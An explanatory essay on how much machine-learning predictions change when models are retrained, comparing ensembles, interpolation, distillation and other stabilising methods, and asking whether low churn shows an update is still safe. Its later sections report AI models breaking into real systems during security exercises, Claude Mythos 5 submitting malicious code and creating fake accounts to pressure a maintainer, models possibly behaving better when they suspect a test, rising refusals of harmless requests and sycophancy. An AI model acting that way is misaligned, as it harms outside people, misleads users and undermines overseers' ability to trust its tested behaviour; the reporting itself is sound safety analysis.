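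*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) was an early test of how much ensemble members need to differ. It compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, they also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds were harder to exploit than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed as well helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. But in both kinds, all the members shared some errors, which a language model could still exploit to get a high score.

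Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Afrin and Shihab make the same point more generally: averaging does not remove an error that all evaluators share, and the error cannot be detected from their scores. Separate pretraining might also make members' changes less correlated when a company retrains them, but Eisenstein and colleagues studied members' errors and did not compare successive versions.

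Researchers could test these explanations by training a set of small models twice, changing one shared input at a time. For example, they could give all the models the same new teacher while keeping the base model, data and preferences fixed, then repeat the experiment with a different new teacher for each model. The difference in how strongly the models' changes correlate would show how much of the shared change comes from having a common teacher.

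### Which kinds of diversity help?

A lower correlation between members is not always an improvement, because adding noise also lowers it. In the earlier example, the average of five members with *r* = 0.4 changes with a standard deviation of 0.072. If the lender adds independent noise that doubles each member's variance, *r* falls to 0.2 and the effective number of members rises from 1.9 to 2.8. But the standard deviation of the average's change rises to 0.085, because the shared change is as large as before and averaging cancels only part of the new noise.

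Raising the temperature creates diversity of this kind. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. This more than quadrupled the spread of the models' answers but changed the error of ten-answer teams by about 1% at most. Giving each model in a mixed team a different template for breaking down the problem lowered error by 4.6%, but this could be due to chance, since they tested six prompt variations.

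Another option is to train each member on different data, but each then has less of it. Suppose the lender divides its new records equally among five models, and each model estimates the average default rate. The models' sampling errors are independent, but each estimate has five times the variance of one made from all the records. Averaging the five brings the variance back to that of the single estimate. Zero correlation alone therefore does not guarantee a benefit, although more complicated models may gain something, as they can from bagging.

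Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. They normally trained both probes in a pair on the same examples. Training them on separate halves of the examples lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not lower it for the other. For the first type, the error rate of the better probe in each pair rose from 18.6% to 21.0%. The share of false claims that both probes accepted stayed about the same.

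Choosing models from different families has a limited effect for a related reason. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of cases that both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more diverse partner has an error rate of 25%, the share is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. Gorbett and colleagues observed this drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

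The same formula applies to churn if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of answers that each model flips. If two models each flip 10% of their answers and the correlation is 0.39, both flip on 4.5% of inputs. Lowering the correlation to 0.11 reduces that share to 2.0%. Halving each model's churn while leaving the correlation at 0.39 reduces it almost as much, to 2.1%, so making members steadier can help about as much as making them more diverse.

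Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes by three different models of similar accuracy with votes by three samples from the best single model. The mixed votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and the correlation between errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the single model's samples. But when Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models on the same benchmark, without matching accuracy, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the trio. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that mixing five similarly accurate models lowered error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

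Training members to disagree can also make an ensemble worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues studied nearly 600 ensembles of neural-network classifiers. Methods that gave up some individual accuracy for more diversity could improve ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity among large networks often did no harm. Large networks that are already accurate make few errors, so forcing them to disagree tends to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

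These comparisons of mixed models and of diversity training measure accuracy, so a lender that mainly wants steadier decisions would also need to check how each model's scores changed in past updates. It could rescore a few thousand old letters with every available version of each model. Among the accurate models, it could then favour those whose scores changed little between versions, and whose changes affected different letters or went in opposite directions.

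## What else keeps predictions steady, and at what cost?

The lender has to run every member of an ensemble for every applicant, and averaging preserves any change the members share, however carefully the lender chose them. Most alternatives keep new predictions close to old ones. They often need less computation and can also reduce shared changes, but they slow down corrections, so some old mistakes last longer.

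### Averaging new outputs with old ones

A forecaster can average each new forecast with earlier forecasts for the same date. Godahewa and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Let *F*ₜ be the model's new forecast, *S*ₜ the published one, and *w* the weight on the past:

$$\text{partial: } S_t=wF_{t-1}+(1-w)F_t,\qquad \text{full: } S_t=wS_{t-1}+(1-w)F_t.$$

Partial interpolation uses the model's previous raw forecast. Full interpolation uses the previous published forecast, which depends on all the earlier ones. If *w* = 0.5 and the lender's model forecasts 100, then 120, then 120 defaults for December, partial interpolation gives 100, 110 and 120, while full interpolation gives 100, 110 and 115.

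Suppose the ideal forecast stays the same and the model's errors are independent from one update to the next, with variance *v*. Raw revisions then have variance 2*v*. Under full interpolation, the variance of the published forecast settles at *v*(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). Each published revision equals (1 − *w*)(*F*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁), so its variance is

$$(1-w)^2\left[v+v\,\frac{1-w}{1+w}\right]=2v\,\frac{(1-w)^2}{1+w}.$$

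The variance of revisions is therefore multiplied by (1 − *w*)²/(1 + *w*). At *w* = 0.5 this is one sixth, the same as for an ensemble of six independent members. Averaging over time can also reduce errors that an ensemble can't. If each month's records shift all six members' predictions in the same wrong direction, and that direction varies from month to month, an average over several months removes much of the error.

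Smoothing slows the forecast's response to real shifts as well as to errors, though. After *k* updates, the published forecast has moved by only 1 − *wᵏ* of the shift. At *w* = 0.5, that is half after the first update, three-quarters after the second and seven-eighths after the third.

Errors are often not independent across updates. A lender that keeps 23 of its 24 months of records also keeps most of its sampling error. At the opposite extreme from independent errors, successive raw revisions are uncorrelated, as they are for an efficient forecaster. The variance of the revisions is then multiplied by (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*), which is one third at *w* = 0.5, so the typical revision shrinks by 42% instead of the 59% for independent errors. No errors cancel in this case, and the method only spreads each warranted revision over several updates.

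Godahewa and colleagues applied interpolation to five forecasting methods on four datasets. Full interpolation at *w* = 0.5 reduced the average revision by about 37% to 50%, which is closer to the figure for uncorrelated revisions than to the figure for independent errors. The table shows their results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on 48,000 monthly series from economics, industry and demography (M4) and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products (M5).

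| Weight on the past | M4: change in error | M4: change in revisions | M5: change in error | M5: change in revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6% | −8% | −0.2% | −21% |
| 0.5 | +2.8% | −38% | −0.3% | −46% |
| 0.8 | +8.2% | −72% | −0.1% | −73% |
| 1 | +15.9% | −100% | +2.7% | −100% |

At a weight of 1, the first forecast for each date is never revised. This made LightGBM's errors 16% larger on M4 but less than 3% larger on M5, so updating forecasts with new observations improved accuracy much more on M4. Godahewa and colleagues suggest that M5's sales data suits heavy smoothing because most of its values are zeros and small numbers, whereas M4 has stronger trends and seasonal patterns.

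Interpolation needs no retraining, and it works even if staff adjust the forecasts by hand or the forecasting method changes. The lender can also change *w* at any time. After fixing a serious fault, it could set *w* to zero for one update and publish the whole correction at once.

Classifiers are harder to average over time, because a new applicant has no earlier score. The lender would have to keep its old models and run them on each new application. With full interpolation at *w* = 0.5, the five latest versions have 97% of the weight, so the lender could run only those five. This takes as much computation as running an ensemble of five, but the lender trains only one new model a month.

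### Replacing one member at a time

The lender could also keep an ordinary ensemble and retrain only its oldest member each month. With *M* members, each update changes the average prediction by 1/*M* of the difference between the new model's prediction and the old one's. If the members' errors are independent, the variance of the change is 2*v*/*M*², compared with 2*v* for replacing a single model and 2*v*/*M* for replacing the whole ensemble at once.

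The next table compares these methods. The steadiness column assumes independent errors.

| Method | Models trained per update | Models run per new input | Fall in typical change | Share of a real shift shown after 1, 2 and 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six members, all replaced | 6 | 6 | 59% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Full interpolation, *w* = 0.5 | 1 | about 5 | 59% | 50%, 75%, 97% |
| Partial interpolation, *w* = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50%, 100%, 100% |
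| One of five members replaced | 1 | 5 | 80% | 20%, 40%, 100% |

Partial interpolation produces the steadiest forecasts at *w* = 0.5. Raising *w* further makes them less steady, because at *w* = 1 the method just publishes each raw forecast one update late. In experiments by Godahewa and colleagues, revisions to LightGBM's forecasts on M5 were smallest at *w* = 0.5 and 0.6, and about a third larger at *w* = 1.

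Replacing members in turn keeps predictions very steady from month to month, partly by postponing change. All five members change between January and June, and the typical difference between those two ensembles is 55% smaller than for a single model, compared with 80% smaller from one month to the next. To make each monthly change as small with full interpolation, the lender would need *w* of about 0.74. The interpolated model would then reflect 26% of a real shift after the first update, compared with 20% for the ensemble, but only 78% after five updates, when the ensemble would reflect all of it.

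Retraining one member a month also makes the effect of a data error smaller but longer-lasting. If June's records are corrupted and the lender removes them in July, only the member trained in June is affected, so the error in the average is a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. But the error remains until November unless the lender retrains that member early. An outdated pattern that all five members have learned takes five months to disappear completely.

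### Choosing between the old and new model

Adam and colleagues run the deployed classifier alongside its replacement and choose between the two predictions for each input. Their simplest rule uses the new model's prediction only if the new model is more confident. Using the old model's prediction can't cause a negative flip, so the rule can never increase the negative flip rate.

With a threshold of 0.5, this rule gives the same yes-or-no decisions as averaging the two scores. If an applicant's old score is 0.45 and the new one is 0.60, the new model is more confident because its score is further from 0.5. Its score and the average, 0.525, are both above the threshold, so both methods refuse the applicant.

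A stricter rule also compares how strongly, on average, each model favoured its final answer across the saved stages of its training. It uses the new model's prediction only if that prediction beats the old model's on both measures. The rule produced fewer negative flips than an ensemble of seven on all 13 datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 2.0%, against 2.2% for the ensemble. On a set of film reviews, it was 2.2%, against 3.2% for the ensemble and 6.4% for ordinary retraining.

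These results somewhat overstate the rule's benefit, since always choosing the old model would produce no negative flips. Adam and colleagues guard against this by reporting only methods at least as accurate as an ordinary retrained network, but the ensembles were more accurate than such a network. However, the rule needs much less computation, because it requires training one network per update and running two, while the ensemble requires training and running seven.

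The choice depends on comparing the two networks' confidence levels, but on CIFAR-10, poor calibration had little effect. Both networks were overconfident in much the same way, and correcting this changed which one was more confident for only 324 images. The change improved the choice on 20 of these, worsened it on 29, and made no difference on the other 275.

Adam and colleagues tested a single update. With repeated updates, a decision can change even when the two latest models agree. Suppose the May model confidently accepts an applicant and the June model rejects the same applicant with less confidence, so the lender follows the May model. In July, the lender drops the May model and compares the June and July models. If both reject the applicant, the decision changes. To avoid this, the lender would have to keep the May model as well, and the number of models to run would grow with every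 update.

The old model's confident mistakes are the most likely to survive. If a large employer closes, the old model may still predict with high confidence that the workers will repay, because its training data contained no evidence to the contrary. The new model, whose training data include only a month of defaults, may predict default with less confidence. Adam and colleagues assume that old and new data come from the same distribution, which excludes such cases. Selective fallback for language models has the same weakness.

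### Training the new model to imitate the old one

Running two models for every applicant may cost too much. The lender could instead train the new model to partly imitate the old one. In 2016, Cormier and colleagues proposed a "stabilization operator" that pulls a new classifier towards the previous one. Distillation, a later and simpler method, uses the deployed model as the new model's teacher. Codistillation also penalises disagreement, but between two new networks, so it doesn't tie either one to the deployed model.

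For each past applicant, let *y* be 1 if the applicant defaulted and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be the deployed model's score. Distillation replaces the label *y* with the target

$$(1-w)\,y+w\,g.$$

*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method is closely related to a more natural goal, finding the most accurate classifier whose average divergence from the old one stays within a chosen limit. For common measures of error and divergence, the best such classifier predicts (1 − *w*)*p* + *wg*, where *p* is the applicant's true risk and *w* depends on the limit. Training on the blended targets moves a model toward exactly this prediction. If *p* = 0.4, *g* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.5, the model learns to predict 0.3.

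In theory, distillation gives the lender the same result as averaging scores over time, but with only one model to run. It also has the same delay. If the lender distils from the latest deployed model every month, the score moves from 0.2 to 0.3, then to 0.35 and 0.375, as each update removes half of the remaining error. Unlike a weight applied after training, distillation can't be undone without retraining the model.

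The 2016 method used a slightly different target, later called the anchor loss. It blends in the old model's score only for past applicants whose outcome the old model predicted correctly. For the others, it uses the true label and gives them an adjustable weight. Suppose a group of applicants has a true default risk of 0.6 and the old model scores them all at 0.6. At *w* = 0.5, the target is 0.8 for the 60% who defaulted and 0 for the 40% who repaid. If those who repaid have full weight, the average target is 0.48, so the new model would accept applicants whom the perfectly calibrated old model refused. With distillation, the average stays at 0.6. Halving the weight of the applicants who repaid would also bring the average back to 0.6, so the problem depends on the settings. Jiang and colleagues also found that distillation did considerably better than the anchor loss in experiments.

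Real networks don't reproduce their targets exactly. In the experiments by Adam and colleagues, distillation reduced negative flips by 21% to 55%, depending on the dataset. It beat the seven-member ensemble only on the income data, with a rate of 1.26% compared with the ensemble's 1.34%. On the film reviews, distillation lowered the rate from 6.4% to 5.0%, while choosing the more confident of the old and new networks lowered it to 2.5%.

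One reason may be that a network's predictions keep changing during training. Adam and colleagues cite an experiment in which only about 15,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images stayed correctly classified once the network had learned them. A new network could therefore match the old one's prediction halfway through training but differ from it later. Adam and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 pictures of house numbers, choosing each step so that it should not increase the error on any picture. This prevented many, but not all, of the prediction changes during training.

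Distillation also requires extra training to choose *w*. Jiang and colleagues train a model for each candidate weight and keep the most accurate one that meets the churn limit. Adam and colleagues tried nine weights. A lender could reuse last month's choice, but then it couldn't be sure that churn stayed within the limit.

Starting the new network from the old one's parameters is simpler still and needs no extra training. This cut negative flips on the film reviews to 3.9%, a lower rate than with distillation. But on about half of the datasets it made the new network less accurate than one trained from scratch, so Adam and colleagues excluded those results.

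### An adapter for language models

Companies often adapt a language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the base model unchanged. When a new base model replaces the old one, they have to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a second round of training to make the new version behave more like the old one.

The second round starts from the new adapter and uses the same training examples. At each position, the procedure checks whether the model being trained would choose the correct token. If so, the model learns to match the ordinary new version's probabilities; otherwise, it learns to match the old version's. After training, only the resulting model has to run.

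The table shows some of the results. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a short text, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

| Update and test | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
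| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The largest reduction, about 40%, was in the first of these updates, and roughly half of it came from higher accuracy. MUSCLE lowered the error rate from 27.1% to 20.5% and the share of errors that were new from 38% to 30%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the model gained accuracy by combining the knowledge of both versions, much as an ensemble does. Extra training may also have helped. Giving a model the same second round of training without the old version's probabilities would show how much.

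MUSCLE worked best when the old and new versions were about equally accurate. It had little effect on multiple-choice tests when the new version was much better, and it lowered accuracy when the old version could hardly do the task, as with Phi 1 on mathematics. The method also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens, so Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, which changed the vocabulary.

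When the model being trained is wrong, it learns from the old version even if the old version was wrong too, so it keeps some old mistakes by design. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people learn to work around a model's familiar errors, so a new wrong answer can be worse for them than the old one. That argument is reasonable for someone who checks the model's summaries every day, but less so for the lender's borrowers, who never see the model and can't learn to work around its errors. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that biases might pass from the old version to the new one, but they did not investigate this.

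The lender couldn't use MUSCLE on the model that reads its hardship letters, because the AI company sends the lender only the model's decisions. The lender would need to run an open-weight model itself or persuade the company to do the extra training.

### Penalising revisions during training

Forecasters can train a model to revise its forecasts less. In 2023, Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke did this with N-BEATS-S, a version of the forecasting network N-BEATS. During training, the network forecasts the same future periods from two starting dates, one period apart. The loss is

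$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instability}},$$

where the second term grows with the difference between the two forecasts. For a range of values of *λ*, forecasts became steadier without losing accuracy, and some became more accurate.

Godahewa and colleagues compared N-BEATS-S with ordinary N-BEATS forecasts averaged over time. On M4, full interpolation at *w* = 0.4 produced errors about 2% smaller and revisions 17% smaller than N-BEATS-S did. On M3, another set of monthly series, N-BEATS-S was slightly more accurate, but interpolation was steadier.

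For a given loss of accuracy, the penalty reduced revisions more in StableSQF, a newer network that Van Belle and colleagues used to forecast whole probability distributions.

| Increase in error | M4: penalty | M4: full interpolation | M5: penalty | M5: full interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −26% | −13% | −60% | −45% |
| 1% | −30% | −23% | −65% | −60% |
| 2.5% | −45% | −34% | −78% | −82% |

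For modest stabilisation, the penalty gave steadier forecasts at the same accuracy. Very strong penalties made the forecasts nearly flat. On M4, a penalty weight of 0.875 increased the error by 47% and still left some revisions, whereas never revising the first forecast increased it by 29%.

A penalty can also apply to just one part of the distribution. The tails matter most to a warehouse that sets its safety stock by the highest plausible demand. When overall error on M4 was allowed to rise by 1%, a penalty aimed at the tails cut revisions there by 51%, compared with 40% for a uniform penalty. However, the tail forecasts lost more accuracy under the targeted penalty, 3.9% compared with 2.4%.

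Both forecasts in the penalty come from the same parameters, so the method reduces revisions caused by newer inputs. It doesn't directly limit the churn that occurs when the lender retrains the network from a new seed. If a loan applicant submits the same form twice, the penalty has nothing to reduce. A lender that retrains every month would therefore need to combine it with one of the other methods.

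Running a penalised network takes no more computation than running an ordinary one, but the lender must retrain it to change *λ*. The penalty also makes the network less responsive to recent data in general, because noise can't be separated from real changes in advance. If defaults jump because an employer has closed, the network's forecast may stay too low for several months.

### Retraining less often

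The cheapest way to avoid churn is to leave the model alone, although forecasts will still change as newer inputs arrive.

In the 2026 version of his study, Zanotti retrained his models at intervals from one week to a year, and added daily series from M4 to the two sales datasets. Forecasts from models trained on many series at once were generally as steady or steadier when he retrained less often. Point forecasts lost less than 5% of their accuracy even with no retraining for a year. Estimates of uncertainty went out of date faster, but the loss was typically below 2% when he lengthened the interval moderately. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data, and waiting up to eight weeks for weekly data. He estimates savings of up to 75% in computing costs.

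These results depend on the model learning from thousands of series together. When Zanotti fitted a separate exponential smoothing model to each product, longer intervals still made the forecasts steadier, but their accuracy kept falling as the intervals grew. A single product's history is short, so a few new weeks of sales can change the estimate a lot.

LightGBM's forecasts of M5 sales are a partial exception. Spiliotis and Petropoulos found in 2024 that these forecasts became slightly less steady with less frequent retraining, although they stayed as accurate. According to Van Belle and colleagues, Spiliotis and Petropoulos attribute this to decision trees splitting their inputs at fixed thresholds, so that a small change in recent sales can push a product across a threshold and make its forecast jump. This explains why the forecasts can jump between retrainings, but it is less clear why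 frequent retraining should make the jumps smaller.

Retraining every three months instead of every month would reduce the lender's churn, but how much depends on the cause. If scores change only because of new seeds, each retraining still changes them by the same amount, so the total change over a year falls by two-thirds. If they change because the economy drifts at random, each retraining reflects three months of drift and typically changes scores √3 times as much as a monthly one would, so the total falls by only 42%.

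Old mistakes last until the next retraining. That retraining can correct them fully, whereas averaging and distillation preserve part of them each time. The lender could also retrain early if it discovers a serious fault.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests setting the retraining interval by comparing the cost of churn with the cost of stale predictions. In its example, retraining costs about $1,000 in engineers' time and deployment risk, and an outdated model costs $500 a day. Retraining is then worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days.

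That $1,000 doesn't include what flipped decisions cost the lender or its applicants. If each retraining changed 300 decisions and each change cost the lender $20 in complaints and staff time, the total would be $7,000 and the threshold 14 days. The paper recommends doubling and halving such estimates to see whether the decision changes. Here the threshold could be from 3.5 to 56 days, so the lender would need to find out what a flipped decision costs before choosing between monthly and quarterly retraining.

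## Does a low rate of change show that an updated model is still safe?

Retesting a model after every update costs money, so the lender may want to treat low churn as evidence that last month's safety tests still apply. Suppose a language model sorts each hardship letter into one of four outcomes: reply automatically, ask for documents, pause payments or pass the letter to staff. The lender counts a failure whenever the model doesn't pass on a letter from a borrower in danger, perhaps from an abusive partner. The old version failed on 20 of 10,000 test letters of all kinds, or 0.2%. The new version chooses a different outcome from the old one for 300 of the 10,000, or 3%.

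### How far can the failure rate move?

Let *a* be the share of test letters that are negative flips (new failures) and *b* the share that are positive flips (repairs). The failure rate changes by *a* − *b*, and the share of pass/fail verdicts that change is *d* = *a* + *b*, so

$$|q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}|=|a-b|\le a+b=d,$$

where *q* is the failure rate on the test letters. A verdict can change only if the outcome changes, so *d* is at most 3% and the new failure rate is somewhere between 0 and 3.2%. At best, the update repaired all 20 failures and the other 280 changes were harmless. At worst, all 300 changes were new failures.

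The range would be narrower, and more worrying, if exactly 3% of the verdicts had changed. At most 20 of those 300 changes could be repairs, so the failure rate would have risen to at least 2.8%. But the lender would have to grade the new outcomes to count the changed verdicts, and it would then know the new failure rate without needing the bound.

Low churn is also much more useful as evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If the old failure rate had been 20%, the new one would be between 17% and 23%. With the same churn, an old rate of 0.2% could rise to 3.2%, which is sixteen times as high. To be sure the rate had no more than doubled, the lender would need churn of at most 0.2%, but the lowest churn of any ensemble in Bahri and Jiang's experiments was 0.54%.

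The lender already has verdicts for the 9,700 test letters whose outcomes didn't change, so grading the other 300 would be enough to show whether the updated model is still safe on the test letters. If a language model does the grading, it should be the same version as before, because Yu and colleagues found that newer judges get some cases wrong that older ones got right.

### What the test letters leave out

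A model that gets a perfect score on a small test may still sometimes fail. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 15 requests for harmful biological work that any careful model should refuse, making each request five times. The four Anthropic models each refused all 75 times. The usual 95% confidence interval still allows a failure rate of up to 4.9%, and the true uncertainty is larger because five repeats of one request are not five independent tests.

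Real letters may also differ from the test letters. If 1% of them are unlike anything in the test set, failures among them could add a percentage point to the lender's failure rate, five times the original figure, even if the test showed no churn.

Anthropic's tests missed a serious problem in this way. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Such failures were also rare. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, which involved six runs. That is about 4 in 100,000, and at that rate a test of 10,000 runs would show no failures about two-thirds of the time.

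Safety also depends on the software around a model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models on their own with the same models inside agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With one model, an agent called DrugAgent raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points. The lender could keep the same model, with no churn when tested alone, and still make its system much less safe by changing the program that calls it.

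### A steady classifier that misses more

Suppose the lender also trains its own safety classifier, which alerts staff to any letter that scores 0.5 or above for signs of danger. Each letter from a borrower in danger has an average score over many training runs, and these averages are normally distributed across letters, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Each network adds an independent, normally distributed error to each letter's score, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the errors change at every retraining.

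The table covers only letters from borrowers in danger. In an ordinary month, only the random errors change. In a bad month, mislabelled records also lower every network's scores for these letters by 0.05.

| Classifier and month | Missed before | Missed after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary month | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| One network, bad month | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
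| Five networks, ordinary month | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Five networks, bad month | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The single network has almost the same churn in an ordinary month as the ensemble has in a bad month. The single network's new misses and repairs cancel out, but nearly all the ensemble's changes are new misses, and its miss rate quadruples.

The ensemble is still the better classifier, since it misses fewer letters in both kinds of month. But it can make a fault harder to notice. If the lender investigated whenever churn among these letters exceeded 5%, it would catch the bad month with one network but not with an ensemble of five. An alarm for an ensemble therefore needs a lower threshold.

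The fault would be even harder to see in churn measured over all letters. If one letter in a hundred comes from a borrower in danger, the ensemble's 3.1% is only about 3 letters in every 10,000. The lender should therefore measure misses directly on a separate set of letters known to come from borrowers in danger. With 1,000 such letters, it would expect about 9 misses before the bad month and 38 after. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would bring the miss rate back to 0.9%, but staff would get more false alarms unless the scores of ordinary letters had also fallen.

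Churn also would not reveal a lasting failure that all five networks share. For example, they might give a score of 0.1 every month to any letter in a language missing from their training data.

### When a large change is a repair

Making a model safer can require changing it a great deal. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government research organisation that published it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Nobody was harmed.

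Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the seven models they report for this replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

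They then put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the other attempts stopped.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
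| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 must have changed at least 59.7% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from fail to pass. A company that rejected updates with high churn would have kept Mythos 5, the more dangerous model.

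GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly stopped when it ran into practical obstacles. A more capable successor with the same tendencies could overcome some of those obstacles, which may partly explain the higher rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with Astra is uncertain because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real tools.

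The improvement in the newer Claude models is also uncertain because they considered much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test may behave better than usual, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from this rather than from better alignment.

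Another test also gives reason for caution. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models rank in the same order as in the institute's scenarios, but the rates for the two newer models are at least 30 times higher. The tests use different scenarios and count different things as harm, so the rates from one can't be used to estimate the rates in the other.

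### Refusals and flattery across releases

A model whose answers barely change in one update may still change a lot in the next. Weidener and colleagues also gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 questions about protein design. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, the majority answer over five tries never switched between refusing and helping. Between 4.6 and 4.7, it changed from helping to refusing for 23 questions, 21 of which concerned harmless human proteins. Refusals on the harmless questions rose from 33% to 77%, which made the model less useful, while refusals on the most dangerous ones stayed at 100%.

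Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, so a filter in front of the model may have caused them. If so, averaging several models behind that filter would not have reduced the change.

By contrast, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), models from two families declined to give a reliability score to a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups, but this refusal weakened in both families within one version cycle. One version refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but through its programming interface, it gave the claim a score of 25 without objecting. The lender therefore needs to test a model through the same interface it uses for borrowers' letters.

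*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers some evidence of stability. It concludes that refusals vary less within a model family than between families, even over several generations. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals on a test about toxic language rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. But the verdicts could have changed on anywhere from 2% to 15% of the prompts and still produced those averages. The rate of harmful answers is more informative because it stayed below 0.12%, so two versions can differ on at most 0.24% of those verdicts.

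Refusals are also an imperfect measure of harm. In the tests of science agents, harmful requests to GPT-6 Luna on its own succeeded 2.7% of the time, but the model explicitly refused only 46% of them, so about half failed without an explicit refusal. A drop in refusals might mean that a model does more harm, or only that it now gives harmless answers where it used to refuse.

Researchers have also tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored Gemini models from 1 (none) to 5 on 350 prompts that invited sycophancy. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell with Gemini 3.0. Averaged over all the instructions tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42. Anyone who compared only those two models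 would have missed the increase in sycophancy with Gemini 2.5.

A short instruction to correct false premises lowered the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger effect than the change between model generations. Changing the instructions can therefore call for a retest as much as changing the model. The scores are open to question, because Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was the main judge and also had the best score, and the human raters who checked its judgments were Keough and people close to him.

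*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no trend towards more sycophancy over time among 102 models from 17 companies. This is compatible with Keough's result, since changes in individual model families can cancel out in an industry-wide trend.

### What must a company retest?

Existing rules on updates do not limit churn. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and each update passes the agreed tests.

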